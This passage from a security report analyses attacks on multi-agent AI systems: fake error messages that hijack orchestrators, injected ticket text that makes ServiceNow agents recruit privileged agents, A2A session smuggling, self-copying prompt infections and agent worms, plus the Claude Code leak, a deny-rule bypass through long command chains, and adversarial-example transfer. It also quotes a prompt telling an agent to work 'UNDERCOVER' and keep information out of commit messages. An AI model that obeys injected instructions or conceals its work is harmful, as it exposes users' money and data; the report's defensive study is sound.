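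OX's 2026 figures are less informative about ordinary servers. OX Security's *Arbitrary Command Execution (RCE) on any system running a vulnerable Anthropic MCP* reports more than 150 million downloads and "up to 200K servers" open to complete takeover. The second figure is an upper estimate of possible exposure, not a count of servers OX tested. Claw Times reports that OX also compromised 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces in a test. If so, most of those marketplaces had weak defences against malicious submissions, but the test didn't measure how many of the servers they already listed were harmful.

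## Instructions passed from one agent to another

In the invoice example, the agent that reads the invoice hands the job directly to the agent that can approve payments. Many frameworks instead put another agent, the orchestrator, in charge of the others. It divides up the user's request, gives each agent a task, reads each report and chooses the next step.

These reports let the system adapt. If the reading agent reports a damaged file, the orchestrator can ask another agent to repair it. But a report may repeat some of the supplier's text. The orchestrator then receives this text in a message from one of its own agents, and may turn it into a task for an agent with more privileges. This is another confused deputy problem, like the one with MCP servers.

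Almost all the evidence for such attacks comes from researchers' own tests. None of the main studies, published between 2024 and 2026, names a real victim.

### False error messages

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe an attack they call control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes what the system does next. They distinguish the content that agents exchange from "metadata", such as status reports and error messages, which guides the system's next step. To imitate metadata, the attacker wrote a fake error message in a file or web page, claiming that the file had to be run before anyone could view it. When a user asked the system to open the file or page, the reading agent passed on the message, and the orchestrator told another agent to run the file.

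The attacker controlled only the file or page. The attack could work only if the user had the system open it and the system had an agent that could execute code. The researchers tested three frameworks near their default settings, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. The main test used a web page that led the system to download and run a malicious file. For comparison, they also had the user ask for the malicious action directly, and tried three injection texts from earlier research.

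| Framework and orchestrator | False error message | Direct request | Earlier injection texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 26% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 1% | not given |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 6% | 1% |
| CrewAI, default | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 45% | 50% | 0% |

The rates behind these averages differed widely between models. MetaGPT's rate was 90% with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, while AutoGen's Round-Robin reached 100% with GPT-4o-mini. AutoGen's averages fell to between 19% and 22% when a single web page held both the false message and the code.

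Each agent in Round-Robin could see part of what the others had done, and that was enough for the attack to work. Round-Robin calls its agents in a fixed order, so the attack didn't depend on an orchestrator choosing the wrong agent.

Direct requests worked in 67 cases, 61 of them with Gemini models. GPT-4o never carried out a direct request, yet systems built on it often ran the same kind of code after a false error message. A refusal by one agent didn't always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

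Hijacking is a form of indirect prompt injection under the usual broad definition, since the attacker's text arrives in a document and the agents act on it. Triedman and colleagues conclude that it is a different attack, but the near-zero rates in the last column show only that three older texts failed on these systems. In tests by Lazer and colleagues, the result also depended on the wording.

All four models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested six agents that analysed financial documents, but they also used 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Instructions passed between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. This is closer to a worst case than an average, because they revised attack texts that failed and reported the most vulnerable model's result for each type of attack. Neither study can show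 how often models released in 2026 would fail.

### Three agents and an invoice

Suppose the reading agent can only open documents, the orchestrator can look up orders and assign tasks, and the payment agent can pay suppliers and edit their bank details. An attacker sends an invoice with a note that resembles a processing error. According to the note, the invoice can't be processed until someone replaces the supplier's bank account.

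The reading agent can't edit bank details, so it reports the problem. The orchestrator treats the report as an obstacle to the user's task and instructs the payment agent to change the account. The payment agent receives a normal request from its usual source and makes the change. None of the three agents has exceeded its permissions, but the next payment goes to the attacker.

The developer could prevent this by having the reading agent return only restricted data fields:

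| Field | Permitted value | What ordinary code does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | Up to 12 digits | Rejects a number it has already paid |
| Order number | Digits only | Looks up the order and its supplier |
| Amount | A positive number | Compares it with the order |
| Status | "Read" or "unreadable" | Sends unreadable invoices to a person |

The framework rejects any content that doesn't fit a field, and ordinary code decides the next step instead of the orchestrator's model. The code pays only the account already on file. The note about the bank account doesn't fit any field, so the payment agent never receives it.

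The attacker can still put false values in the fields. The code would catch an amount that didn't match the order, but it would pay a well-forged invoice for a real order. The restriction also inconveniences honest suppliers, because one that has changed banks must now reach a person some other way. If the developer adds a "comments" field to solve this, and a model with access to bank details reads it, the original problem returns.

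A structured format isn't enough if its fields can hold instructions, as they could in the handover experiment by Lazer and colleagues.

Paul and Nandy tested a different defence, in which each agent cryptographically signs its messages and attaches a record of where they came from. They report that this cut successful attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The size of the drop is surprising, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can still sign its messages, just as the reading agent in the invoice example could have signed its false report. The record of origin may explain some of the improvement, but Paul and Nandy didn't measure its effect separately.

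They also limited each agent to the tools for its role. This stopped every attempt in their tests to use a tool outside that role, but it wouldn't protect the invoice system, where changing bank details is part of the payment agent's job. With all four defences in place, they report that 4.2% of attacks succeeded overall. Their results for the separate categories of attack average only about 3.2%, so the overall figure is best read as approximate.

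Securing each agent separately can also leave the system open to attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL, a design that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted data. Without an attack, the notification agent sent a summary of an applicant to one colleague on Slack. When an injection was present, it also sent information out by email, although the other two agents' plans hadn't changed. Presumably the notification agent based its plan on a message that already contained the attacker's text. If so, the system needed to check the message passed to that agent, as well as protect each agent internally.

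### Agents that recruit one another

In the invoice example, the developer decided which agents would work together. ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for help-desk tickets and other internal work, lets agents find each other. If an agent on its Now Assist platform can't finish a task, the platform searches for another that can.

In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, showed that an attacker could exploit this search. He created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's, and put instructions in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then had an agent categorise the ticket, a harmless task. That agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent, which could read and edit records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the new one, which the user could read.

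Three settings made the recruitment possible, and all were on by default:

- The underlying model supported the search for other agents.
- The platform put agents published to the same channel, such as a chat assistant, in the same team.
- It marked published agents as discoverable.

The attack also needed tools that ran without a person's approval. AppOmni doesn't say whether this was a default setting too. The agents acted with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the user who had written the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user an administrator's role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

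ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. That makes it harder to fix than an ordinary flaw, because customers can't just install a patch. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for tools that edit records or send email, and dividing agents into small teams so that an agent that reads strangers' tickets can't recruit a powerful one. It also recommends its own monitoring product, but customers can make the other two changes without buying anything.

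### Sessions with somebody else's agent

One company controlled all the agents in the ServiceNow test. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different organisations find each other and share work, so an agent may have to interact with one that an attacker runs.

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack on agents connected through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. An A2A session can last for many messages, and both agents can remember earlier ones. A malicious agent can therefore accept a genuine request, send the other agent extra questions or instructions, and only then return the expected answer. Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. Unlike a malicious document, whose wording is fixed, a malicious agent can change its approach according to the replies it gets.

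Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a user's financial assistant asked an outside research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant asked what looked like clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. For this second demonstration, Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

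Both attacks required the victim's agent to connect to the malicious one and keep a session open with it. The second also required a trading tool that worked without the user's confirmation. The researchers could see the extra messages in a developer's interface, but a typical chat product would show the user only the final news summary. The researchers reported no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible.

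The A2A protocol worked as designed, and Unit 42 doesn't describe the attack as a flaw in it. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as is common with LangGraph. The ServiceNow case shows that even these systems are unsafe if strangers can write text that their agents read.

Unit 42 mainly recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. It also suggests ending sessions that drift from the original request and checking the other agent's identity with a signed description. An identity check stops impostors, but it doesn't help if the genuine agent is malicious or has been compromised by an injection. At the time of publication, Unit 42 had not seen the attack used outside its own tests.

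### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction can also tell an agent to repeat it to other agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on simulated chains of agents. The first agent read a malicious email, PDF or web page, and later agents edited or summarised its work. To steal data, the attack had to control at least three agents: one that read the document, one that could open a file of personal data, and one that could write code to send the data out.

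Self-copying mattered most when each agent saw only the messages from the agents just before it. An instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent there. When all agents shared the full conversation, copying mattered less, and it lowered the success rate of data theft in longer chains. Lee and Tiwari attribute the drop to the extra work of reproducing the instruction at every step.

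GPT-3.5 was harder to infect than GPT-4o, partly because it garbled the instruction or failed to act on it. GPT-4o recognised attacks better, but when an attack succeeded, it carried out the malicious task more accurately. These results suggest that a more capable model isn't automatically safer, although a comparison of two old models can't establish a trend.

The researchers also simulated towns in which agents talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached all ten agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 rounds, and all fifty in the largest after about 11. The spread depended on the agents' memory system, which chose what to recall partly by having a model rate each memory's importance. The instruction soon died out unless it included wording that raised its own rating.

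Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced attacks by only 5%. Combining the labels with special symbols that marked agents' text stopped every attack in the test. But the symbols alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers reworded the attacks, after which 76% succeeded. A determined attacker might find a similar way around the combination.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three open-source frameworks for personal agents, which keep files and memories between sessions. Such an agent may save text from a stranger's message in its notes. When a scheduled task later loads the notes, the model reads the text again, possibly after a restart and without any action by the user. If the text leads the agent to post in a shared channel, a second agent may read the post and save it too.

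In each framework, one initial message led to a chain of three infected agents. A further chain of three crossed from one framework to another. No human action was needed after the first message. In a separate test, an agent with few permissions passed instructions to one that could run commands, and the second agent carried them out.

The researchers did all of this on their own accounts. They withheld the frameworks' names and the exact attack texts because the developers were still working on fixes. They report 100% success with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but don't say how many times they ran the tests, so the percentage shows little about reliability. They inferred from how often scheduled tasks run that an attack could spread to every reachable agent "within minutes", but they did not measure it.

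Removing individual permissions helped only partly. On one framework, turning off messaging stopped the spread, but the first agent stayed infected. Turning off file writing prevented lasting infection but not the spread. Preventing both required removing both permissions, and an agent that can't save files or send messages isn't much use as a personal assistant.

### Blocking the return of saved instructions

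Zha and Wang's proposed defence, RTW-A, concentrates on the order of events. They describe the attack as:

$$W^{\tau}(f) \prec R^{\uparrow}(f) \prec A^{H}$$

The symbol $\prec$ means "comes before". $W^{\tau}(f)$ is a write of attacker-influenced text to a file $f$, $R^{\uparrow}(f)$ is a later read that shows the file's contents to the model, and $A^{H}$ is a high-risk action, such as running a command or messaging another agent. Each step may be normal on its own, so ordinary permissions don't detect the attack.

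RTW-A breaks the sequence at different points, depending on the kind of data:

- It labels a file as tainted if its contents came from outside or from an agent that had read untrusted text. The model can't read a tainted file while it is able to take high-risk actions.
- It locks the files that define the agent's identity and rules, so that only an administrator's update can change them.
- It lets the model propose new memories, but it loads only those that fit a fixed format and come from a permitted source. Free-form instructions for the future don't qualify.
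- After the agent reads an outside message, it can still summarise or classify it. High-risk actions are blocked or need approval until a reset or an outside check clears the agent.

The software around the model enforces these rules, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. In the invoice example, an agent that had just read the supplier's text could summarise it but couldn't make a payment on its own.

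Zha and Wang prove that the full sequence can't occur under RTW-A. The proof is short because it assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and action and never loses a label. Those assumptions are difficult to meet, especially if an agent can reach its files by some other route. The proof also assumes that the software denies high-risk actions outright, but the design lets a person approve them, so a user who approves a malicious action would complete the sequence.

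The researchers tried the defence on one of the three frameworks, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say it didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they give no figures for delays or for harmless actions it blocked. Those figures matter for an agent that answers email, because every message it reads comes from outside and every reply is a high-risk action under these rules.

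## What attackers learn from published models, prompts and configurations

When Unit 42 got a financial assistant to buy shares, it assumed the attacker already knew which tools the assistant had. A real attacker would have to find out. They could ask the assistant, as Unit 42 did in its other demonstration, or might find the answer in a file the victim has published.

Suppose the developer of the invoice system puts its exported workflow file in a public repository as a sample of their work. The file lists the agents, the tools each one can use and the order in which they run. An attacker who reads it can write an invoice with a false error message that fits the payment agent's real tools. If the file shows that a person approves every payment, the attacker may not try. Without the file, the attacker could still have tried different invoices until one worked, but each failure might have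 alerted the company.

| Artifact | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model configuration | The architecture, and often the model that the developer started from |
| Chat template | The markers that separate instructions, user text and tool results |
| System prompt | The agent's rules and the names of its tools |
| Workflow file | Tools, data sources, permissions and the order of steps |
| MCP configuration | Which tool servers the agent uses, how they start and sometimes their passwords |
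| Weights | The model itself and traces of its training |
| Code repository | Any of the above, plus credentials in current or older versions of files |

Some of these details make known attacks easier. For instance, Ananto and colleagues had to know a framework's tool-call format to forge a call, and a chat template may contain that format. MITRE notes that public artifacts often reveal what task an AI system performs and how. But a published file may be out of date or describe a prototype, so an attacker still has to check that it matches the running system.

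Attackers who have already broken into a company can look for better material in private sources, such as software repositories and the systems that manage training data. MITRE's *Discover AI Artifacts* covers these searches. Attackers use what they find to choose what to steal or disrupt, and to improve their attacks. MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* also includes the data that a system records when people use a model. For the invoice system, these records might show which kinds of invoice the agents had paid without question.

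### Identifying the parent model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. If the original model is open-weight, an attacker who identifies it can download it and prepare attacks on it.

The configuration file may include the parent model's name. If it doesn't, an attacker can narrow the search using the architecture, because fine-tuning normally leaves the number of layers and parameters unchanged. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the document that accompanied its open-weight models, lists 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters for the larger model, and 24 layers and 20.9 billion parameters for the smaller one.

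An attacker who has a fine-tuned model's weights can compare them with those of each candidate parent. Earlier research cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that fine-tuned models stay very close to their parents in parameter space, so the candidate with the smallest differences is probably the parent. The comparison requires both sets of weights and a matching architecture, and heavy retraining makes it less reliable.

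Someone who can only chat with a model has to learn about it from its outputs. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examines the list of tokens (words and pieces of words) that OpenAI used for its models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and for gpt-oss. The list includes glitch tokens, which the models rarely or never saw in training. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat one of these, the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with an unrelated word in Malayalam.

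Finke then asked several models to translate about 50 unusual Chinese tokens and name the language of each, four times per token. GPT-5 got 18 of them right every time and about as many wrong every time. Claude 4, from Anthropic, always answered correctly. If a model of unknown origin fails on many of these strings, it probably uses OpenAI's token list.

This is a rough test of ancestry. Finke designed it to study training data, so it has no measured error rate for identifying unknown models, and Claude 4 was the only comparison from another company. Another developer could also train a completely different model with OpenAI's token list. The test works best for checking a suspicion the attacker already has.

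### What weights reveal about training

OpenAI describes gpt-oss's training data only in general terms. Finke looked for more detail in the model's embeddings, which represent each token as a row of numbers. Training changes a token's numbers whenever that token appears, so their size gives some information about what the model has read.

About 936 tokens had very small embeddings, with a length of around 2, while the longest exceeded 200. Finke thinks the small ones probably never appeared in training. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every training step. If nothing else changes an embedding, its length after $T$ steps is roughly

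$$n_T = n_0(1-\eta\lambda)^T$$

where $n_0$ is the starting length, $\eta$ the learning rate (the size of each training step) and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Someone who knew the other values could estimate how many steps OpenAI had used. Finke suggests such an estimate but doesn't calculate it, and an outsider would have to guess the learning rate, which also usually changes during training.

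Many of the largest embeddings outside English belonged to the names of adult and gambling websites. GPT-5 could explain some of these phrases, so Finke concludes that it had seen them in training. The models were more likely to recognise phrases with more GitHub search results (a rank correlation of 0.448). The phrases may therefore have come from GitHub, but phrases that are common there may be common elsewhere too.

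Finke also speculated that OpenAI had trained the model on coding last, because words such as "code" had unusually large embeddings. The evidence is weak. Finke later called one of these tokens, "ocode", a probable red herring because it is part of "pseudocode".

An attacker gains little from this except strings that confuse the model. A company's fine-tuned model can reveal more about the company. Minder and colleagues compared 33 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The team had trained 20 of the fine-tuned models on false facts, for example about baking. Other researchers had made the remaining 13 to study particular behaviours, such as giving risky financial advice.

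The method uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. The researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x_i) - h^{\mathrm{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x_i)$ and $h^{\mathrm{base}}_j(x_i)$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models at position $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. They translated this difference into related words. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote, which pushed its answers towards the subject of its fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on lists of numbers alone. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist,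 it wrote about cat coffee.

To measure how much these clues revealed, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. Other agents could only chat with the models. A separate model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Information available to the agent | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or higher) |
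|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

An attacker needs the weights of both models to use this method, but doesn't need the exact parent. In tests on two model families, the agent did about as well with an earlier ancestor, the version that continues text but hasn't yet been trained to answer questions.

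The traces were strong because each model's fine-tuning data concerned a single narrow subject. Training for a wider field left a partial trace, and the broad training that produces a chatbot left little or none. The method recovers the subject and style of the data, not individual records. An attacker might learn that a company had fine-tuned a model only on disputes with suppliers, but this experiment gives no reason to think the attacker could learn the suppliers' names.

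### Live credentials

A leaked credential is more immediately useful to an attacker than anything they can infer from a model's weights, because it may give access to a system without further work. In 2025, Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy of the cloud security company Wiz looked for leaked credentials at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. They reported that 65% of the companies had leaked "verified" secrets (SecureWorld, *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds*, 2025). "Verified" normally means that a scanner has confirmed that the credentials worked.

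It is unclear how many companies the 65% figure is based on. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* says that Wiz examined 50 companies, but 65% of 50 is 32.5. CyberMaterial's *Forbes AI 50 Firms Leak Secrets* applies the percentage only to companies with a detectable presence on GitHub. That group would be smaller than 50, which would explain the fraction.

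Wiz searched more thoroughly than most scanners do. According to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*, it examined each repository's full history and its forks (copies made by other users), including deleted ones. An attacker can therefore still find a password that a developer has removed from the current version of a file. One company with 14 members and no public repositories had still leaked secrets, presumably through someone's personal account, while another with 60 public repositories had leaked none.

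GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers public GitHub activity more widely. The company, which sells software for detecting such leaks, found 28.65 million new secrets in about 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to code) during 2025. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than the year before.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files related to MCP and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when detected. The others may have expired, or GitGuardian may have had no way to test them. GitGuardian doesn't say how many configuration files it scanned, so the figures can't show how likely a given file is to contain a secret.

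GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP servers. Some tell users to put an API key in the command that starts the server, or to write a database username and password into the configuration file. Programmers often save these files with their code and publish them together. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* recommends that the client obtain a token when it needs one and keep it in a secure vault, so the configuration file only has to refer to it.

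Personal agents have the same problem. Soon after OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that its users had made public. One gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another to all the servers in a financial technology company's cluster.

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Its monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fall to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without the agent. A yearly average of 32 per 1,000 can't be higher than the worst month, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two figures differently or made a mistake. The December figure is the better guide to current practice, though it is also old now.

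GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal figure may not represent companies in general, because GitGuardian presumably got access through its customers. Still, an attacker who gets into a company's private code has a good chance of finding a way into other systems.

### The exposure of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The program's JavaScript was distributed in a compressed form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed code to the original. According to the security company Zscaler (2026), Anthropic's build software created this file by default and nobody had excluded it from the release. The file pointed to an archive of the original code, which anyone could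 download.

The archive held about 513,000 lines of code in 1,906 files. After the researcher Chaofan Shou posted about it on X, people quickly copied the code to GitHub. *Inside Claude Code* reports that they had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed the package. Anthropic sent copyright notices to some of the sites hosting the code, but Zscaler still found it in hundreds of public repositories.

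Readers could now see most of what Claude Code does on a user's computer:

- how it calls the model, runs tools and coordinates several agents
- how it decides whether a command needs permission
- how it connects to MCP servers and stores memories
- its system prompts
- 44 switches for optional features, at least 20 of them unreleased.

The archive did not include the model's weights. Anthropic told Fortune that human error caused the leak and that it contained no customer data or credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

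Some discoveries were mainly embarrassing, such as a prompt quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code source* (2026), which told the agent it was working "UNDERCOVER" and must keep Anthropic's internal information out of its public commit messages. Within days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI also reported a security flaw: Claude Code stopped enforcing a user's list of forbidden commands when a command chain was long enough. SecurityWeek's account of the flaw, *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026), quotes a comment from the code, so Adversa had probably read the leaked source. VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

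Phoenix Security (2026) began looking for flaws within hours of the leak. It started with 100 possible problems, narrowed them down to eight and confirmed three. In all three, Claude Code inserted text into an operating-system command without making it safe first, much as Semantic Kernel did with a city name.

The severity of these three flaws is in dispute. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) gives one a score of 9.3, which assumes an attacker needs no special access. But the same entry says the attacker must be able to influence the program's authentication settings, which many attackers can't do. MITRE's *CVE-2026-35021* marks another as "disputed", and flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Black Eye Grows as External Commodity AI Exposes Vulns* says Anthropic closed Phoenix's report as merely "Informative".

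Criminals used news of the leak to spread malware. Zscaler found a GitHub repository advertised as a working copy of Claude Code with paid features unlocked and no message limits. It appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". The download installed Vidar, which steals passwords and other data, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

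Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) counted 533 downloads of the latest version of this archive by 7 April. Researchers may have made some of these downloads, and the count excludes earlier versions. The same campaign had been running since February and had imitated more than 25 software brands, so its operators needed only the publicity, not the code. Readers could easily take the headline of Help Net Security's *Claude Code source code leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) to mean that attackers had exploited something in the code.

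Zscaler also warned that the leaked source made known flaws in Claude Code "far easier to weaponize". That is plausible, but the company gives no example of an attacker using the source this way. Some people who installed Claude Code on the day of the leak may have received malware from an attack on Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, but that attack didn't depend on the leaked source.

### How much secrecy helps

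Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. By this standard, a company should be able to publish an agent's code and prompts without putting anyone at risk, as long as it keeps the credentials secret.

The invoice system shows why this is a good standard for design. If ordinary code pays only the bank account already on file, an attacker who reads that code learns that a false error message won't redirect the payment. But if the only protection is an instruction in the system prompt not to change bank details, an attacker who reads the instruction can look for wording that gets around it. Hiding the instruction makes the attack harder to prepare but doesn't remove the weakness.

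Code and prompts are also difficult to hide. Users can sometimes get an agent to reveal its instructions, and anyone who installs a coding agent has a copy of the program to examine. Lee and colleagues found mistakes in how coding agents parse commands, similar to the one Adversa reported, without relying on a leak.

Kerckhoffs's principle describes sound systems, though, and many agents are not sound. Secrecy can give a vendor time to find its own mistakes, while publication lets attackers start looking at once, as they did after the Langflow advisory. Publication also helps honest researchers, who are the ones known to have found flaws in Claude Code's leaked source. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that the leak was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but gave meaningful insight into how the tool resists abuse.

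Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore every malicious instruction, and an attacker who knows the exact model and prompt can test instructions in advance until one works. Operators therefore have some reason to keep these details private, but they should choose the agent's permissions as if attackers already knew the model and prompt.

Credentials have to stay secret, and their owners can replace them after a leak, but many don't. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting the file or closing the repository doesn't revoke a credential that somebody has already copied.

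A company can't revoke published weights, so it has to consider what they might reveal before releasing them. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces of that data in the model much weaker. When they used equal amounts of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, the agent they used to identify the fine-tuning material never scored higher on average than the grade for recognising its general subject. They tested this on only three small models, and one of them also learned the intended material less well.

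## Published weights used to prepare attacks on other systems

Suppose the company adds an image classifier to its invoice system to flag scanned invoices that look forged. It has too few forgeries to train a classifier from scratch, so it fine-tunes a public image model. An attacker who identifies that model can use the public weights as a proxy for the company's classifier.

With the weights, the attacker can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the proxy's answer. They can also test as many altered invoices as they like on their own computer, where the company can't see or limit the attempts. An attacker without weights has to estimate the effect of each change from the target's answers. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. A company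 would probably notice thousands of nearly identical invoices.

### Finding a small change that misleads the proxy

The attacker looks for a change that makes the proxy's answer as wrong as possible while staying too small for a person to notice:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_{\mathrm{proxy}}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the change to it, $y$ is the correct label, and $f_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ is the proxy model. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The condition under "max" prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\epsilon$.

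A developer who trains a model calculates how the loss depends on each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The simplest method does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

Each pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so tiny changes to each one can add up to a large effect on the answer. Random noise of the same size usually has a much smaller effect, because the individual changes largely cancel out. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and repeat the calculation after each one.

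### How many attacks transfer

An altered image that fools the proxy may not fool the target. The transfer rate is the share that does:

$$r = \frac{\text{altered images that fool both models}}{\text{altered images that fool the proxy}}$$

Suppose the attacker alters 100 forged invoices and 80 of them get past the proxy. The attacker can discard the 20 failures and send only the other 80. If the transfer rate is 40%, 32 of those will also get past the company's classifier, and the company will flag the remaining 48. If the classifier normally misses 10% of forgeries, about eight of the 80 would have got through unaltered, so altering them got about 24 more through.

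Not all researchers define the rate this way. Arakelyan and colleagues count every altered image that the target misclassifies, whether or not it fooled the proxy. Their count can also include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack.

Repeated attempts can help an attacker less than the success rate per invoice suggests, because attempts prepared on the same proxy tend to exploit the same weakness, and the target either shares that weakness or doesn't. If each invoice had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed with probability $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. But in the extreme case, four companies in ten have a classifier that lets every such invoice through, and the other six have one that stops them all. The average success rate is still 40%, but an attacker who picks one company at random has the same 40% chance of success after ten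 attempts as after one.

The attacker also can't easily tell which invoices to send. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it almost impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered example would fool an unseen model.

### Models inside Android apps

In *Robustness of on-device Models*, an early measurement on real products, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) collected 62,822 Android apps from Google Play and extracted 267 models from 101 of them. All the models were in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for running models on phones. The researchers set aside 182 identical models, which came from a Google image-recognition framework.

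Of the remaining 85 models, 43 (50.6%) were more than 80% similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public model library. The paper's introduction and conclusion instead give 61.18%, which is 52 of the 85. Because 52 is also the number of these models that closely resembled models in other apps, the researchers may have confused the two results.

They then attacked ten of the 43, all fine-tuned from MobileNet, a small image model from Google. They found ten images for each app and altered them with eleven methods. When they used the app's own parent model to prepare the attack, an average of 23% of the altered images fooled the app, compared with 7% when they used a randomly chosen public model. More than three-quarters of the attempts failed even with the parent model, although the abstract describes all ten apps as "successfully attacked".

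Even these rates may be too high. For two of the apps, attacks from a random model had the same success rate of 20% or 30% with almost every method. Perhaps these apps would have got two or three of the ten images wrong without an attack, but it is hard to tell because Huang and colleagues don't give an error rate for the unaltered images.

Success depended heavily on the app. Nine of the eleven methods failed on all ten images for an app that judged whether fruit had gone bad, but every method fooled a skin-cancer app on at least three of ten images. If each attempt had an independent 23% chance of success, a method would fail on all ten images about 7% of the time, so the expected number of complete failures on the fruit app would be less than one.

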